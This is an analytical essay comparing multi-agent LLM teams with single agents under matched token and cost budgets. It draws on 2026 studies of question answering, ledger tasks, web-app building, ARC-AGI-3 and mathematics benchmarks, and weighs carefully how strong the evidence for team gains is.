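Teams beat the single agent only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too small for a useful reasoning trace. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was three points ahead of the best kind of team, but at 10,000 tokens three kinds of team were within a point of it. The deficit lasted only for the two kinds that break the question into pieces.

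Results also varied by model, which the averages don't show. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, debate scored 5.1 points higher than a single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 6.2 points lower with the distilled DeepSeek model. Prompting the single Gemini agent to analyze the question at more length recovered 3.6 of the 5.1 points.

The models did not have to use all the thinking tokens the cap allowed. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote fewer than 300 visible thinking tokens on average, and the sequential team wrote about twice as many. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for unequal comparisons. If a single agent does as well as a team while using no more resources, the team brought no gain. A team's win shows a gain only if the single agent used at least as many resources as the team. By this rule, the unequal thinking makes the single agent's wins stronger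 evidence and the teams' wins weaker evidence.

Sequential teams searched more widely, which helped on some questions and hurt on others. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a team. The teams considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

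Most other comparisons have had similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline was repeated sampling instead. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding planners, critics or debaters to a 7-billion-parameter model did not consistently improve its reasoning.

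To use as many tokens as a debate, a vote needs more samples than the debate has responses, because debating agents also read each other's responses. With three agents and two rounds, a debate has six responses and six readings. If a response makes up 80% of the tokens in one independent sample, then by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula the debate uses as many tokens as 6 + 6 × 0.8, or 10.8, independent samples. A vote among three or even six samples would therefore use too few tokens to be a fair baseline.

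### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Suppose a file shows which of four equally likely boxes holds a prize. Someone who reads the file knows the answer, but someone who reads only the summary "it is one of the two on the left" has to guess between two boxes. The summary can lose information about the prize but cannot add any.

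The data processing inequality states this in general. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context of a single agent, and $M$ a message written from that context. Then

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the file carries two bits about the prize and the summary carries one.

Likewise, the lowest error rate achievable from the full context, $P_e(C)$, cannot exceed the lowest achievable from the message, $P_e(M)$, because a single agent with the full context could write the message to itself and then do whatever its recipient would have done.

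The inequality depends on the single agent using its whole context perfectly, which real models don't do. A message giving the prime factors of 8,633 as 89 and 97 adds no information in this sense, because the number already determines them, but it saves the recipient the work of finding them. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about agents with limited computation, which may do better with a short message than with a full context they must search for the relevant part. The inequality therefore doesn't establish that a single agent will beat a team with the same number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats that as a question for experiments, since exchanging messages is one way of using computation.

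The argument also applies only when the single agent has all the evidence the team has. It doesn't cover agents that hold different documents, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) shows that new evidence from outside can lift the same limit on a debate. Separate evidence may be useful only when the agents combine all of it. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Two agents who pool their results learn nothing about the answer, but all three together can work it out. The agents still have to share what they know. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with divided evidence, debating agents did worse than random guessing among four options.

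Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by damaging the text. They compared a single agent with a sequential team on MuSiQue, using Qwen3-30B with a 1,000-token budget. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the team was ahead in both cases. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead at the heaviest level of damage.

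The inequality alone does not predict this reversal. Both systems apparently received the damaged text, so a perfect reader of that text would still have done at least as well as the team. The result suggests that working in steps helped the model use the information that remained. However, the result comes from one fairly small model, and few real tasks involve text in which 70% of the tokens are random.

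### When one context grows too long

A more common problem is that an agent's context keeps growing as it works. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) argue that much of the theoretical dispute about teams comes from ignoring this growth. In their model, each step becomes more likely to fail as the agent's context gets longer. Passing a summary to a fresh agent resets the context, but the summary may omit something important.

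They illustrate this with an agent checking a ledger, one transaction per step. If the agent's chance of failing at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, and a single failure ruins the result, its chance of completing $L$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

In their invented example, the failure rate per transaction is about 1% for a fresh agent, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff cuts the remaining chance of success by about 2%. The table shows what these assumptions imply if a fresh agent takes over every five transactions.

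| Transactions | One agent succeeds | Fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16.2% |

Handoffs have little effect on the result of the short task but determine the result of the long one. If each handoff instead lost about 10%, the single agent would do better at ten transactions and keep a slight lead at twenty.

Anchan and Sen then measured the two losses on a real ledger task. From runs of single agents and single handoffs, they predicted that a team of agents handling five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at a depth of about 10 steps. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the predicted crossover, and they used only one task and one model.

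This may also explain why broad surveys of teams can show poor results while particular designs do very well. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which repeated sampling beat six automated team frameworks in almost every comparison, often at less than a tenth of the cost. In the same study, a division of labor designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a context-heavy task.

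### Building software

Software projects are long and divide naturally into parts, so they should suit a team. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a report from a company that runs AI benchmarks, compares single agents with teams at building 50 web applications. Each team had a lead agent that could delegate to up to five subagents at once. Browser agents then tested each finished application by clicking through it, and its score was the share of tests it passed.

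| Model and effort | One agent | Cost per app | Team | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, max | 89.0% | $4.82 | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% | $23.77 | 93.2% | $122 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only GPT 6 Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant. The other results do not rule out useful gains. Opus's difference at max effort, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +8.3 points. Each setup ran only once.

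This comparison did not match budgets, but the prices allow a rough adjustment. Sol's medium-effort team cost $3.07, about halfway between the single agent's costs at medium and max effort. Linear interpolation between the single agent's two scores gives about 83.5% at that cost, compared with the team's 84.9%. A single agent with more effort might therefore have achieved most of the one significant gain. Changing models was also better value than adding agents to Sol, since a single Opus agent at medium effort scored higher than either Sol team and cost about half as much as Sol's max-effort team.

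Most of the extra money went on processing the same text repeatedly. Each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the software sends these to the model again with each call. For Opus at max effort, Vals AI counted a median of 224 million of these resent tokens per application for the subagents and 55 million for the single agent.

At max effort, using a team cut Sol's median time from 38 minutes to 28 but raised Opus's from 75 minutes to 174. Sol's lead agent split the work within minutes. Opus's lead agent usually first wrote an agreement on how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

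### Agents that share verified progress

A team has more to gain when its members can build on each other's discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same task and a shared directory, with no leader or assigned roles. The agents recorded results and failed attempts in common logs. Each had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's only for a good reason, such as a clearly better measured result. The baseline was the best result achieved by any of a group of independent agents with the same resources per agent.

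The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which a player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal, then complete several levels. Teams of three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 4.6% of the games on average, the same share as 13 independent agents would. Teams of five solved 8.0%, which matched 33 independent agents. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on this benchmark, so the experiment is evidence about communication between agents, not about the limits of current AI.

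All of the solved games were among four of the 25.

| Game | Best of five independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% |
| Average over all 25 games | 2.2% | 8.0% |

No single agent solved LP85 in 64 runs, while teams solved it in 13 of 20. The figure of 33 agents is much less secure than this result. The rates for AR25 and SB26 imply that single agents solved each of those games only once in 64 runs, and one more success on either would have lowered the figure from 33 to about 26. A pool of 33 independent agents would also match the team's average without solving LP85, so it would not be solving the same games as the teams.

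Teams used about twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three to reach the same score, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. A single agent given all the team's actions also failed to match the team. It never got above 10% on the later levels of LP85 and never finished SB26.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B would need four and two. Alone, each takes six hours. If A can hand over its solution to the first stage after one hour, B finishes the second in two more, and the team takes three. With $k$ agents, $m$ stages and times $X_{ij}$ for agent $i$ at stage $j$,

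$$T_{\text{alone}}=\min_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}X_{ij},\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i X_{ij}.$$

The team's time is never longer in this model, and its advantage tends to grow with the number of stages. With only one stage, the two times are equal. The model assumes that sharing takes no time and that agents keep exploring different ideas. It also requires a reliable signal that a stage is complete, which ARC-AGI-3 provides whenever an agent clears a level.

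### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Two optimization tasks had a reliable score throughout. In the packing task, agents wrote a program to fit puzzle pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and were scored on the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. Twenty teams of three Sonnet agents and 60 single agents had the same total number of agent-hours. The best team reached 0.945 in three hours, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the previous record.

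In the winning team's log, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to help. A second agent wrote a new program from the log's description, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third extended the rule to reward contact with the rectangle's walls.

In the other task, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Their smallest was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human design. The team was run only once. Its agents could repeatedly check their accuracy on the final test images without seeing them, and the winning program met the accuracy requirement by one image in 10,000. The independent agents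 could make the same checks, so this does not obviously favor the team.

Independent agents did better than teams when the budget was small. On ARC-AGI-3 they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, because teams first spent effort on coordination. When five agents shared the action budget of one, they did worse than a single agent on both games tested.

Agents that communicated also did no better than independent agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official check runs only after the agent has finished. One Sonnet agent succeeded on 52.5% of tasks, a team of two succeeded on 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The last figure is an oracle accuracy, which assumes the user can tell which attempt worked. A user who can't would expect about 52.5% from two independent attempts, so the team may still be more useful.

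A larger search can also be mistaken for better teamwork. Park and colleagues report that, in the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), coordinating agents discovered more software vulnerabilities than independent ones, but used more tokens and searched more widely. In the area both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

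### Teams that learn how to work together

The agents in these experiments could test their progress against a game or a score. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied teams that had only each other's reasoning to rely on. Their mathematics and physics team combined o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose older models because stronger ones would have left too little room for improvement.

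The team learned reusable strategies for organizing a discussion, such as who speaks in each phase, what role they have and how the group reaches an answer.

1. The team tried one of 15 training problems from the 2024 AIME, starting with an ordinary debate.
2. o3-mini read the transcript and the result, then proposed up to three changes to the strategy. It did this for six rounds on each problem.
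3. If a new strategy solved the problem, the team tried it on five other training problems.
4. The researchers kept ten strategies that together solved as many training problems as possible, and made no further changes.
5. On a new problem, the team ran all ten strategies. o3-mini then checked the ten written solutions for errors and chose one.

One learned strategy makes use of DeepSeek's tendency to produce unusual derivations, some of which caught cases the other two models had missed and some of which were wrong. DeepSeek presents its derivation, then the other two check the disputed steps without DeepSeek.

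The researchers had o3-mini play every role in the same strategies by itself, with about the same total computing budget. They also ran a team of three o3-mini copies.

| Benchmark | Best member | o3-mini in every role | Three o3-mini copies | Mixed team | Oracle over members' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64.4% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 84.7% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 60.8% | 51.1% |
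| AIME 2026 | 42.2% | 68.5% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 57.8% |
| HMMT 2026 | 26.3% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| TheoremQA physics | 71.1% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 77.2% | 76.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 58.7% | 56.0% | 66.7% | 59.0% |

The mixed team averaged eight points more than o3-mini alone with the same computing budget. A team of o3-mini copies did worse than o3-mini alone, so the strategies helped most when different models carried them out. However, o3-mini was not always the strongest single model for the comparison, since Claude Sonnet 4 was the best team member on TheoremQA physics.

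The team also beat the oracle, because its discussions sometimes produced a right answer that no member had found alone. In an HMMT problem, all three members were wrong at first. o3-mini had correctly found that the answer was the number of divisors of

$$2^4\cdot3^3\cdot5^2\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13\cdot17\cdot19\cdot23,$$

but it counted five primes with exponent 1 instead of six. DeepSeek noticed the sixth, which changed the product from $5\cdot4\cdot3\cdot2^5=1{,}920$ to $5\cdot4\cdot3\cdot2^6=3{,}840$. Claude checked the other exponents, and the team gave the right answer.

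Beating this oracle is weaker evidence of teamwork than it seems. The oracle had one answer from each of three members, while the team worked much longer and produced ten solutions. o3-mini also beat the oracle on three of the five benchmarks when it played every role itself. A stronger test would let the three models make independent attempts until they had used the same budget as the team, then have the same judge choose among their answers. That would separate what the models gained by interacting from what they gained from their differences and from making more attempts.

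A second team (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4.1) learned its strategies on graduate-level science questions. It averaged 72.8% on three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, barely above the 72.1% that Gemini scored alone with the same compute and well below the 79.6% of the team's oracle. At least one of the team's solutions was correct on 87.9% of the problems, so the team often produced a correct answer but chose a wrong one.

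### Recognizing the right answer

Pappu and colleagues suggest that some tasks benefited more than others because of their demonstrability, a term from research on human groups for how readily a group recognizes correct reasoning. To measure it, the researchers took pairs of the team's written solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and had ten other models judge which was right. Random guessing would score 50%.

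| Benchmark | Demonstrability | Best member's accuracy | Team's gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 68.7% | 42.2% | 29.0 points |
| AIME 2025 | 55.9% | 40.0% | 20.8 points |
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 64.4% | 20.3 points |
| BBEH (logic) | 53.7% | 45.3% | 10.7 points |
| GPQA | 53.4% | 72.7% | 7.3 points |
| HMMT 2026 | 51.9% | 26.3% | 13.1 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.7% | 79.7% | 2.7 points |
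| TheoremQA physics | 42.3% | 71.1% | 6.1 points |

The rank correlation between demonstrability and the team's gain was 0.90, and it stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when the researchers left out any one benchmark. But there are only eight benchmarks, and three are successive years of one competition, taken by the same team with the same strategies. Six of the eight demonstrability scores lie within about four points of each other and only slightly above chance, so their order could easily change with different judges. The judges were small or old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. On physics they preferred the wrong solution more often than the right one, yet the team gained six points.

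A competing explanation is that teams gain more where their best member leaves more room for improvement. Across the same eight benchmarks, the best member's accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.76 with the gain, which is not much weaker than the correlation for demonstrability. A team can add at most about 20 points on MMLU-Pro, where its best member scores 79.7%, but almost 58 on AIME 2026.

Demonstrability is still a plausible cause, since the team's last step was to recognize a correct solution among ten. But the researchers measured it on solutions the teams had already written. A direct test would vary how easy the solutions are to check while keeping the problems and models the same, for example by giving the judge either full derivations or only their conclusions.
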